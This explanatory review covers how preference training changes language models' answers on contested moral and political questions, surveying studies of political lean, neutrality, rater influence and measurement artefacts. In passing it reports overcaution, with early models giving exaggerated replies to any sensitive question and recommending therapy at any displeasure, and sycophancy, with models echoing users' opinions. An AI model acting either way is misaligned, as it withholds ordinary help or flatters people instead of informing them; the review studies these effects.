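# Do preference-trained language models track moral reasons or rater approval? Their agreement on contested moral and political questions

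## What is preference training, and what is the question about its effect on moral opinions?

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to favour answers that people approve of. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes the model more likely to write answers like the one they preferred. Developers use it mainly to make their assistants helpful and safe. But a model that has gone through this training and the stages before it also tends to answer disputed moral and political questions differently than it did originally, and assistants from different companies often come down on the same side. The two main explanations for this agreement are that the models respond to the moral reasons that bear on the question, or that the raters simply liked answers with that conclusion.

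*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares how a base model and an instruct model answer the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A base model is trained only to predict text, and developers train it further to make the instruct model, which is an assistant. In the paper's illustration, the base model's answer takes neither side, and the instruct model's favours immigration.

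The change can also run from partisan to neutral. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the same unfinished sentences to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with the left-leaning "a right, not a privilege", followed by a complaint that 87% of US counties have no abortion provider. It completed "Medicare for All would", about a proposal for universal health coverage, with the right-leaning "be a disaster for the American people". The instruct version's output described abortion access as a complex and sensitive topic and began a list of arguments for each side. For the health proposal, it produced a plain description. An account of what training does to moral opinions has to cover both kinds of change.

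### How the training works

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next word or piece of a word. For OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish their training data, the main body of text takes up about four terabytes, according to Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no built-in format for a conversation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that even the convention that "I" in a prompt means the user and "you" means the model comes from later training.

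Post-training is everything that developers do to a base model to make it an assistant. It uses far less data than training the base model does. For OLMo 3, the example answers take up three gigabytes and the preference data less than one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three steps OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT model, and most developers still follow this pattern with variations.

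The first step is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. Hired workers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to reproduce them. As in pretraining, the model is trained to raise the probability of each next word, but on different text. A base model might continue a question with more questions, while the fine-tuned model answers it. The examples teach politeness and format, but an example answer about abortion or taxes also contains a conclusion, which the model can learn too.

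In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and raters rank them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this. Each entry in the data set contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, but not the rater's reason for the choice. An answer on immigration may have won because its argument was better, its tone was kinder, or the rater agreed with it, and the entry would be the same in each case.

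From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score predicting the raters' approval. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, with r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

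P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a score has no natural zero and nobody can read it as a measure of how correct an answer is.

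The formula also assumes that raters' choices are noisy readings of one underlying scale of quality. This assumption is harmless for many requests, but less so for contested ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that supports more immigration and 40% prefer one that opposes it. The best-fitting scores then differ by about 0.4 in favour of the first answer. Raters divided into two camps would therefore produce the same gap as raters who all held the same view but were each a little careless.

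The third step is optimization. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, in the case of InstructGPT) changes the model so that the scores rise. The developer adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model, the aim is to maximize

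average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and β sets the price of that difference. Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

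The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the formula is a good guide to what can affect the finished model. The probability of an answer is its probability under the starting model times a factor that grows with its score. Two answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, while a higher-scoring answer gains on a lower-scoring one. When β is small, even a slight lead can make the answers much more uniform. Neither the starting probability nor the score directly measures the quality of an argument, so moral reasons have an effect only if the starting model already responds to them, or if the raters' choices, and therefore the scores, depend on them.

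Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the last equation for the score r, which expresses r in terms of the two models' probabilities. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula lets a developer fit the language model directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

Developers now combine these methods. Tam notes that Meta trained Llama 3.1 over several rounds with example answers, a selection of the model's best outputs, and DPO, and used no reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, adds a stage in which the reward comes from a checkable result, such as whether a piece of code passes its test. Developers train current reasoning models this way. The method helps little with questions about immigration or abortion because no test settles the right answer, so developers still depend on example answers and somebody's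 approval for those questions.

### Who the raters are

The raters for early systems were contractors. OpenAI hired 40 of them for InstructGPT after a screening test. They came from Upwork and Scale AI, two companies that supply online piecework, as *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) recounts. OpenAI trained them and wrote detailed instructions for each task. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly these contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. They found that a second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred the new model about as often as the first group did. They left open how such models perform where people disagree about the right behaviour, and questions about immigration fall into that category.

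Today the rater is often another model. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early version in which a language model labels pairs of answers for qualities such as harmlessness, and humans contribute only a written rubric. Bhatia and colleagues observe that in widely used preference data, models have often written the answers too, and an existing reward model has scored them. They see a risk of monoculture, because such data may miss much of the variety in what people value.

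"Rater-approved" can therefore mean approved by the people who wrote a document, as a model applied it. The early systems were partly similar, since the contractors of 2022 also worked from written instructions. But when an instruction is vague, forty contractors will use their own judgment and interpret it in different ways, while a single rating model is likely to interpret it in much the same way every time.

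Outsiders can seldom look up these documents and choices. Developers' model cards describe the aims of training in general terms, and *Whose Norms?* (2026) notes that they do not give the full post-training data or the criteria for reward. That paper found that the change from base to instruct model differs between model families, and it could offer only a correlation between the stated aims and the observed changes.

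Most of what raters approve or reject has nothing to do with moral or political controversies. Among the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 12.4% were open questions of any kind. Ceron and colleagues classed about 2.3% of the documents in OLMo 3's preference data as leaning left or right. If raters' approval changes a model's answer on the death penalty, it may do so through a few direct comparisons between answers on that subject, or through raters' liking for a tone or style that happens to go with one conclusion.

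### Stance, contested question and opinion

A stance is the position an answer takes on a question, which can be support, oppose or neutral. To measure stances, Bhatia and colleagues drew up 550 questions on 11 topics, had each model answer every question five times, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Averaging a model's stances over a topic gives its profile on that topic, for example mostly neutral on immigration with some support.

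They call a question value-laden if it needs a normative judgment and not just recall of a fact. The question about closing the gates is value-laden, while "What is the current immigration rate?" is not. The narrower term "contested question" means a moral or political question on which informed people still disagree after reflection. The 11 topics include contested ones, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, but also racism, where the basic verdict is not contested. Agreement among models on the death penalty needs a special explanation, but agreement that racism is wrong does not, since nearly all the people who wrote and rated their texts would say the same.

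A single answer is weak evidence of a model's opinion, because the same model can answer differently on the next try. Ceron and colleagues therefore tested their models on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. They varied the wording of each statement and the instruction, and repeated every combination 30 times, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement. A score near 1 or −1 means that a model consistently supports or opposes a policy, and a score near 0 means that its answers are split between the two. A model's "opinion" is the stance that its answers take reliably across repetitions and rewordings.

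That definition does not require the model to believe anything. When Tam gave the base version of Llama the words "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it continued in the voice of that conservative think tank, and after "The ACLU fights for" it continued as the civil-liberties organization, in the first person plural. Each text takes a stance, but it would be odd to ask which stance the model holds. An instruct model's stances are more consistent. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) discuss one theory that would explain this, that a base model can produce a wide range of characters and post-training narrows the range to one, the helpful assistant. On this theory, an instruct model's opinions are that character's opinions. They acknowledge that a simpler explanation would also fit their data, that post-training just makes the output less varied, with no character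 involved. Under either explanation, we can study the pattern of answers without settling whether a belief lies behind it.

### Four explanations of a shared conclusion

Ceron and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that the large commercial models consistently lean left, while smaller open models are more mixed. Suppose several assistants all oppose a strict limit on immigration. Their agreement has at least four possible explanations, which would also be available if they all favoured the limit. For each explanation, there is an observation that would support it over the others.

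The models may be tracking the considerations that bear on the question, such as the interests of migrants, the effects on wages and public services, and a political community's claim to decide its own membership. If so, their answer should change when a relevant fact changes, even where raters would favour a different answer. To test this, one could describe an imaginary country and change the facts so that the case for limiting immigration becomes much stronger, while keeping the question's tone and political slant the same. A model that tracks these considerations would then revise its conclusion. The test needs cases where reasons and rater approval favour different answers, because raters also respond to reasons, and a model that merely copied their verdicts would look sensible in familiar cases.

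On the selection hypothesis, the models reach the conclusion because answers containing it won approval, whatever the reasons for it. A good test is to reverse the approval and hold everything else fixed, including the base model, the prompts and the quality of the arguments on each side. If selection is at work, the conclusion will reverse too. Selection also tends to make models give an approved answer where the reasons for it don't apply. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early and harmless case in which some models in training gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who had expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to too much weight on harmlessness in the training. Example answers can have a similar effect, insofar as somebody chose them,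 but whether they or the comparisons have the larger effect is a separate question.

A model may instead inherit its leaning from pretraining. The pretraining text may contain more writing, or more persuasive writing, on one side, and the later stages may leave that leaning in place. Only inheritance predicts that two models with identical post-training will differ if their base models differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this for reward models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. This result concerns single words and reward models, so it does not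 show that a stance on immigration is inherited in the same way, but it does show that identical ratings can produce different values.

Finally, the shared conclusion may come from how the studies measure opinions. Many use forced-choice questions, which make a model pick one of the listed options. Tam argues that such questions rule out balanced answers, and that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the format, since Llama's instruct version gave even-handed answers when it could write freely. Models may also favour an option because of its place in the list, which is why Grief-Albert and colleagues let theirs answer in free text. If this explanation is right, the agreement should vanish or change sides when the researcher reorders the options, rewords the question or removes the need to choose, without changing the model. A model that tracks reasons should reach the same conclusion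 despite these changes, and so should one with a firmly trained or inherited stance.

Measurement effects can be hard to separate from the other causes. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that in six model families the base models were close to neutral in how favourably they answered about China, while the post-trained versions were not. This seems to be evidence that the leaning was not inherited from pretraining, but the study could not rule out that the base models already had it and that post-training only made them responsive enough to multiple-choice questions for it to show.

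More than one of these explanations can be true of the same answer. OLMo 3 opposes restrictive migration policy at every stage that Ceron and colleagues tested, before and after post-training, and only the strength of the stance varies. The pretraining text could account for the direction and post-training for some of the strength, though part of the difference in strength may arise because base models follow instructions badly and so answer inconsistently. Tracking and selection are also compatible, because tracking concerns what the model responds to now and selection concerns how it came to respond that way. Raters who consistently preferred well-argued answers could have unintentionally selected a model that responds to arguments. Selection threatens to debunk a conclusion, that is, to remove its support by showing that its cause has no connection with its truth, only if raters preferred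 that conclusion regardless of the argument.

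## How far do model opinions move after training, and towards whom?

Reports of political bias in language models often conflate three claims: that post-training changed a model's answers (a shift), that the answers moved mostly to one side (a direction), and that the new answers match those of some group of people, such as Democrats or college graduates (a resemblance). A model that begins to decline questions about abortion has shifted, but neither to the left nor to the right. A model can also lean left without any shift if its base version already leaned left. And a model that moves left may end up further left than people on the left, so that it resembles no actual group.

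### Comparing a model's answers with people's

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point for measuring how closely models' opinions resemble people's. The researchers built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, had already put these questions to thousands of Americans, and its data showed how the whole sample and 60 demographic groups had answered. The researchers gave the same questions to nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to every option, rather than a single answer, so that they could compare these probabilities with the survey percentages.

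The options in most of these questions have an order, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everybody chose "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all", and the comparison should reflect that. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one option counts as a distance of 1. With W for this distance and N for the number of options, the score for a question is

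alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model's overall score is the average over all questions.

Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options, and a model puts all its probability on the first. To match the people's distribution, 30% of the model's probability must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the score is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. A model that chose at random, with 25% on each option, would be only 0.5 away and would score 0.83, even though the first model gave the most popular answer. The score depends on how spread out a model's answers are as well as which way they lean, so a model can score lower just by becoming more certain of the same answer.

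None of the nine models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an instruct model, matched the public less closely than the base model davinci, although its extra training was meant to fit it better to human preferences. Some of that drop could be due to a loss of variety like the one in the example.

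### Which groups the models came to resemble

The base models were much alike. Their answers were closest to those of moderates, people with lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics, perhaps because the models had all learned from similar internet text. The answers of OpenAI's instruct models were closest to those of liberals, well-educated people, people with high incomes and people who are not religious.

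Santurkar and colleagues note that this profile resembles that of the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, who were predominantly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. The match is weak evidence that the raters passed on their own opinions. The workforce description they cite covers age, ethnicity and education, but not whether the raters were liberal. Almost no raters were over 65, and the instruct models represented that age group badly, but so did the base models, which were trained without rater feedback.

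AI21's instruct model is an exception because it still resembled the same groups as the base models. Evidently, post-training does not have to make a model answer like a liberal graduate. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were not liberal on every topic either, and their answers on religion were closest to those of conservatives.

Text-davinci-003 reproduced the most common answers among liberals but not the disagreement among them. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option. This included approval of President Biden, which is not that uniform in any real group of Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues built an artificial version of each political group's answers that put nearly all the weight on the group's most common answer. The model's answers matched these exaggerated versions of liberals and moderates better than the real ones, which was not true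 of any of the other models. Comparing only the most common answers would therefore have made the model look highly representative of Democrats.

Newer models show a related pattern when asked to answer as a member of a group. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three pairs of base and instruct models, from the Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 families, on 59 Pew questions about economics. The models had to answer as, for example, a Democrat, a Republican or a Protestant. The base versions came closer to the real distribution of answers in every condition. They reduced the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the instruct versions exaggerated them to about twice their real size. The instruct versions still had the information, though, because they mostly gave better estimates than the base versions when asked directly what percentage of a group would choose each option.

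In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, at several stages of training, on 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The base version of Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanians, and the chat version 4.5 points more. The gap in agreement between Americans and Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points, also in the Americans' favour. The base version agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but the chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The other assistants in the study followed similar trends. Agreement with Americans did not change significantly relative to agreement with Germans or Australians.

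These changes amount to a few points, in small models that developers have long since replaced. They are also changes in the gap between two levels of agreement, so the American lead over Jordan would grow if agreement with Americans rose or if only agreement with Jordanians fell.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a reward model can resemble a group of people without the assistant trained on it coming to resemble them. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model behind Starling, an openly released assistant for which GPT-4 had supplied the ratings. They had it score answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, filling in each country in turn. Its ranking of countries closely followed that of US citizens in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the finished assistant did not adopt this ranking and still ranked countries much as its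 base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training doesn't change a model's opinion on a topic if the training prompts don't cover it.

According to Ryan and colleagues' summary, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that training on human feedback makes models express stronger political views and echo the user's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of left-leaning answers on subjects such as gun rights. If a model echoes its users, the group it resembles depends partly on who is asking. A survey question with no information about the user measures only the model's default answer.

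### How far the answers moved, and in which direction

Measuring a shift requires the base and instruct versions of the same model. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested three such pairs on policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study (CES), a large survey of US voters. They placed people and models on a single scale using principal component analysis, which finds the dimension along which answers differ most. For 2022, this dimension accounts for 32% of the variation in answers to 46 questions. Strong Democrats average about −3 on it and strong Republicans about +4.2. Each model answered every question ten times, five of them with the options in reverse order, and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

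All three models moved towards the Democratic end:

| Model | Shift on the 2022 questions | Shift on the 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

On the 2022 questions, Qwen's shift was nearly half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The base versions mostly started near the centre, within about one point of people who lean towards neither party. Llama's base version was an exception on the 2022 questions. It started at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, so it had less distance to move. The instruct versions all ended up near the strong Democrats. They scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, where strong Democrats scored −3.06, and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 questions, where strong Democrats scored −2.53.

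A base model's position near the centre is harder to interpret. The three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and they were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. Such a mix averages out near the middle, but so would random answers. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first. Changing the order left more than 85% of the other three models' most frequent answers the same, so they were not simply guessing. But after instruction tuning, the models' answers were as consistent as those of strong partisans, so part of the shift may be a weak leaning that became consistent rather than a new one.

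Not all models start near the centre. In an experiment on survey questions in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), the starting model gave the liberal group's position on 82% of the political questions before the experimenters trained it.

Models can also become more neutral after training. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test of political stances built on politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Google's Gemma to 22.1% in the instruct version, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper suggests that developers may be training for neutrality. This need not contradict the CES results, because the CES prompt told each model to pretend to be a voter and to answer "Support" or "Oppose" in one word. The next section covers whether such forced-choice questions measure an opinion at all.

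A model whose average position is close to that of strong Democrats can still differ from them on individual issues. When Aldahoul and colleagues broke the results down by issue for their full set of 43 models, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models were furthest left on health care, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between the two parties' strong supporters. Mistral Large combined liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion with a strongly conservative one on policing.

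The result also depends on whom the models are compared with. On the voters' scale, every model was on the Democratic side. When the same researchers asked the models to vote on bills as members of Congress, the models spread over nearly the whole range between the two parties. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models in the first test and among the most conservative in the second. The models played different roles and answered different questions in the two tests, so neither result is clearly their true position.

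### Current models

Most of the studies above tested models that few people still use. The revised version of Aldahoul and colleagues' paper includes newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was one of the least liberal models on the voters' scale, but it was only slightly more conservative than the average weak Democrat.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models with multi-turn role-play instead of survey questions. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of them scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average was not clearly different from zero. The models' scores hardly changed during a conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues also found the Grok models to be the most conservative on average, so the general lean to the left and its main exception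 both appear under two quite different methods.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistently models treat paired requests from opposite political sides. In tone, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 39.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 only 25.2%. The four models were more consistent in helpfulness, scoring between 64% and 77%. Newer models are not reliably more consistent. The average of the two scores rose from 40.8% for GPT-4 to 64.7% for GPT-5, then fell to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. A low score shows that a model treats the two sides differently but not which side it favours, so these results are not evidence for or against a left lean.

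All of these models already have successors. As Grief-Albert and colleagues note, developers do not release the base versions of their frontier models. Outsiders can therefore measure which way such a model leans and whom it resembles, but more testing cannot show them how far post-training moved it. It is reasonable to guess that it moved in the same direction as the open models, but the size of the move is unknown.

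### Moral questions outside party politics

Researchers have found that training also changes what models say about moral questions that have no left-wing or right-wing answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruct version of Llama 3.1) and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or to report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as in deciding whether to save water during a drought (Dolan 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

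The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a tendency to judge harm from doing something as worse than the same harm from doing nothing. They also tended to recommend keeping things as they were, even when a change would help more people. They were more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism required no action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

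The other bias was towards the word "no". Suppose a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and contradict itself by answering "no" again when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping. 404 Media reports that this bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models, using everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The bias had also appeared in a second experiment with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas.

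To find where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The base version showed neither bias strongly, and the version tuned as a chatbot showed both. The third version, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments and did not show them either. Centaur's result counts against the objections that a base model answers dilemmas too erratically for any bias to show, and that fine-tuning of any kind would have the same effect as chatbot tuning. The evidence is still thin because it comes from a single family of models, and the paper concludes only that tuning for good chatbot behaviour may introduce or amplify the biases.

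If that is right, it complicates the idea that models take over their raters' opinions. The people in these experiments showed little of the yes-no bias, so the models probably did not learn it by copying how people judge dilemmas. In Dolan's article, Maier traces the biases to what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. The models may have learned a caution that was approved of in chatbots and applied it to dilemmas where it makes no sense, much as some earlier models came to recommend therapy at any sign of displeasure. Training would then have moved the models' opinions in a clear direction, away from people's opinions rather than towards those of any group. This also suggests that training on approval can lead a model to moral verdicts that none of its raters would endorse.

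Researchers disagree about what the yes-no bias is. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) attributes it to how the options are presented rather than to a change in moral judgement. On either account, a change in phrasing that should make no difference may change the verdict a model gives someone who asks for moral advice. The four models in the main experiments are now old, so their scores should not be treated as representative of current assistants.

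Training for general helpfulness seems to have reduced one model's concern for animals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) first trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answers to questions and summaries, and another on 5,000 examples of programming. On a test of 30 English questions that scored how well answers took animals into account, the model scored 60.2% before the second round of training. The copy trained on helpfulness scored 35.7%, and the copy trained on programming scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the score before that round.

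Reinforcement learning with a reward model lowered the scores further. On the same 30 questions, a model trained this way on helpfulness prompts scored 15.4% and one trained on programming prompts scored 30.3%, after only 1,500 prompts each. But the two used different reward models, so the kind of prompt may not fully explain the gap. Seawell and colleagues think that human preference data contain little about animals, because raters' instructions do not mention them and users rarely ask about them. If so, concern for animals would fade during training because nobody rewarded it, even though nobody disapproved of it.

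One of their examples shows what the score measures. A farmer who is considering a cull asks for help with several hundred wild horses. The model trained on helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, with a budget, and scored 0%. The model trained on programming also described culling as perhaps the most effective method, but it added that culling is hard to do humanely, mentioned fertility control and rehoming, and scored 100%. Neither model opposed the cull, but only the second raised the animals' interests without being asked. The difference in scores therefore reflects what the models mentioned, and not necessarily a difference in their verdicts.

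The same study reports a loss in general moral reasoning, but the evidence for it is weak. On 67 English questions about morally uncertain situations, the model trained on programming scored 71.9% and the one trained on helpfulness scored 46.4%. In a separate run that added questions in Malay and Hindi, the gap on the English questions was 2.8 points and not statistically significant. The gap on animals was more robust and also appeared in languages other than English, even though all the fine-tuning data were in English.

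Even the result on animals may not be specific to compassion. The model trained on helpfulness fell from 56% to 22% on the test's control questions, which suggests that it had become worse at answering in general. The helpfulness data are also known to contain errors and poorly written answers. A single language model graded all the answers. Seawell and colleagues had no third kind of training data, such as mathematics, for comparison, so we cannot tell whether helpfulness examples are unusually damaging to a model's concern for animals or programming examples are unusually harmless.

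## Are the measured opinions real, or produced by the way the questions are put?

The tests that placed instruct models near strong Democrats allowed only a one-word answer, "Support" or "Oppose". A critic can object that this format produced the opinion, because the same model might have listed arguments for both sides in an ordinary chat.

### The objection to forced-choice questions

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of this objection. It examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents agree or disagree, strongly or not, with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier works that gave language models this test,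 10 used prompts meant to make the model choose exactly one option.

Röttger and colleagues showed ten instruct models the propositions and the four options, but left out the instruction to choose one. Four of the models, including three of the four GPT models, never gave a usable answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one about three quarters of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the unusable answers. In 95 of them, the model said it could not express an opinion. Only 6 of the 100 were refusals, while 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side only, so a model can say it cannot express an opinion and still argue for one side. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the side a model takes when forced to choose is poor evidence about the model.

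Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, the overall results of GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording, so their general position was not random, even though the test could not locate it precisely.

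In a last experiment, the two models had to give their opinion in free text, such as a blog post. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test now mostly disagreed. No proposition changed in the other direction, which suggests that one of the formats favours a yes or a no regardless of the proposition. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes went from left to right. The format therefore affects a model's verdict, but the experiment doesn't show what a model writes when it is free to stay neutral, because the free-text prompts also required a clear stance.

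*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the forced-choice Political Compass Test on the grounds that fixed options make large-scale comparisons of models practical and that earlier work found the same direction of bias across different questionnaires. The paper concedes that the format misses much of what a model would write in an open answer. The agreement between questionnaires is also weaker evidence if they all require a choice, because they would then share any distortion that this requirement causes.

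### What one model writes when it can stay neutral

Tam's study had Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences instead of choosing between answers. The sentences covered contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as how to cook a steak. Tam compared the texts produced by the base and instruct versions, as well as their internal states as they processed each prompt.

The internal state at a given layer of this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in this space that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. With h for the internal state and ω for that direction, the partisan score of a prompt is the projection

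s = h · ω

where a positive score means that the state resembles those for Republican tweets, and a negative score that it resembles those for Democratic ones. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. The instruct model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4. A range depends on only two extreme values, which for the base model came from the prompts about the ACLU and the Heritage Foundation. But the standard deviation, which takes all 84 prompts into account, also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

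The texts changed in a similar way. On every political prompt, the instruct model wrote text that Tam judged balanced. The base model had called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment, while the instruct model began listing the presidency's key aspects. Both models gave similar advice on cooking steak.

A measure of political leaning can easily pick up something else. The instruct model's scores centre on 0.169, slightly to the Republican side, although its texts do not lean right. Tam traced about two thirds of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet and does not depend on the prompt. Much of the rest came from an internal feature that responds to formal writing with numbered points, a style that was more common in the Republican tweets.

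The study covers only one small model from 2024, and other developers train their models differently. Tam fitted the partisan direction to the instruct version only, so the base version's scores cannot be read as left or right. The comparison of spreads therefore uses a scale made for one of the two models. Tam judged the texts to be balanced without independent raters to confirm it, and some readers might disagree. For example, the instruct model's text on federal diversity programmes begins with what they are "designed to promote", which is how their supporters would introduce them.

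### How users perceive free-text answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people in the US rate the slant of the answers, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant, but Democrats saw it as milder.

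This result counts against the idea that the left lean exists only in questionnaires. Some of the questions, such as whether the US should keep or abolish the death penalty, invited a choice, but the models could have responded without making one. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the penalty should be abolished, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to stay neutral gave strong arguments for both sides.

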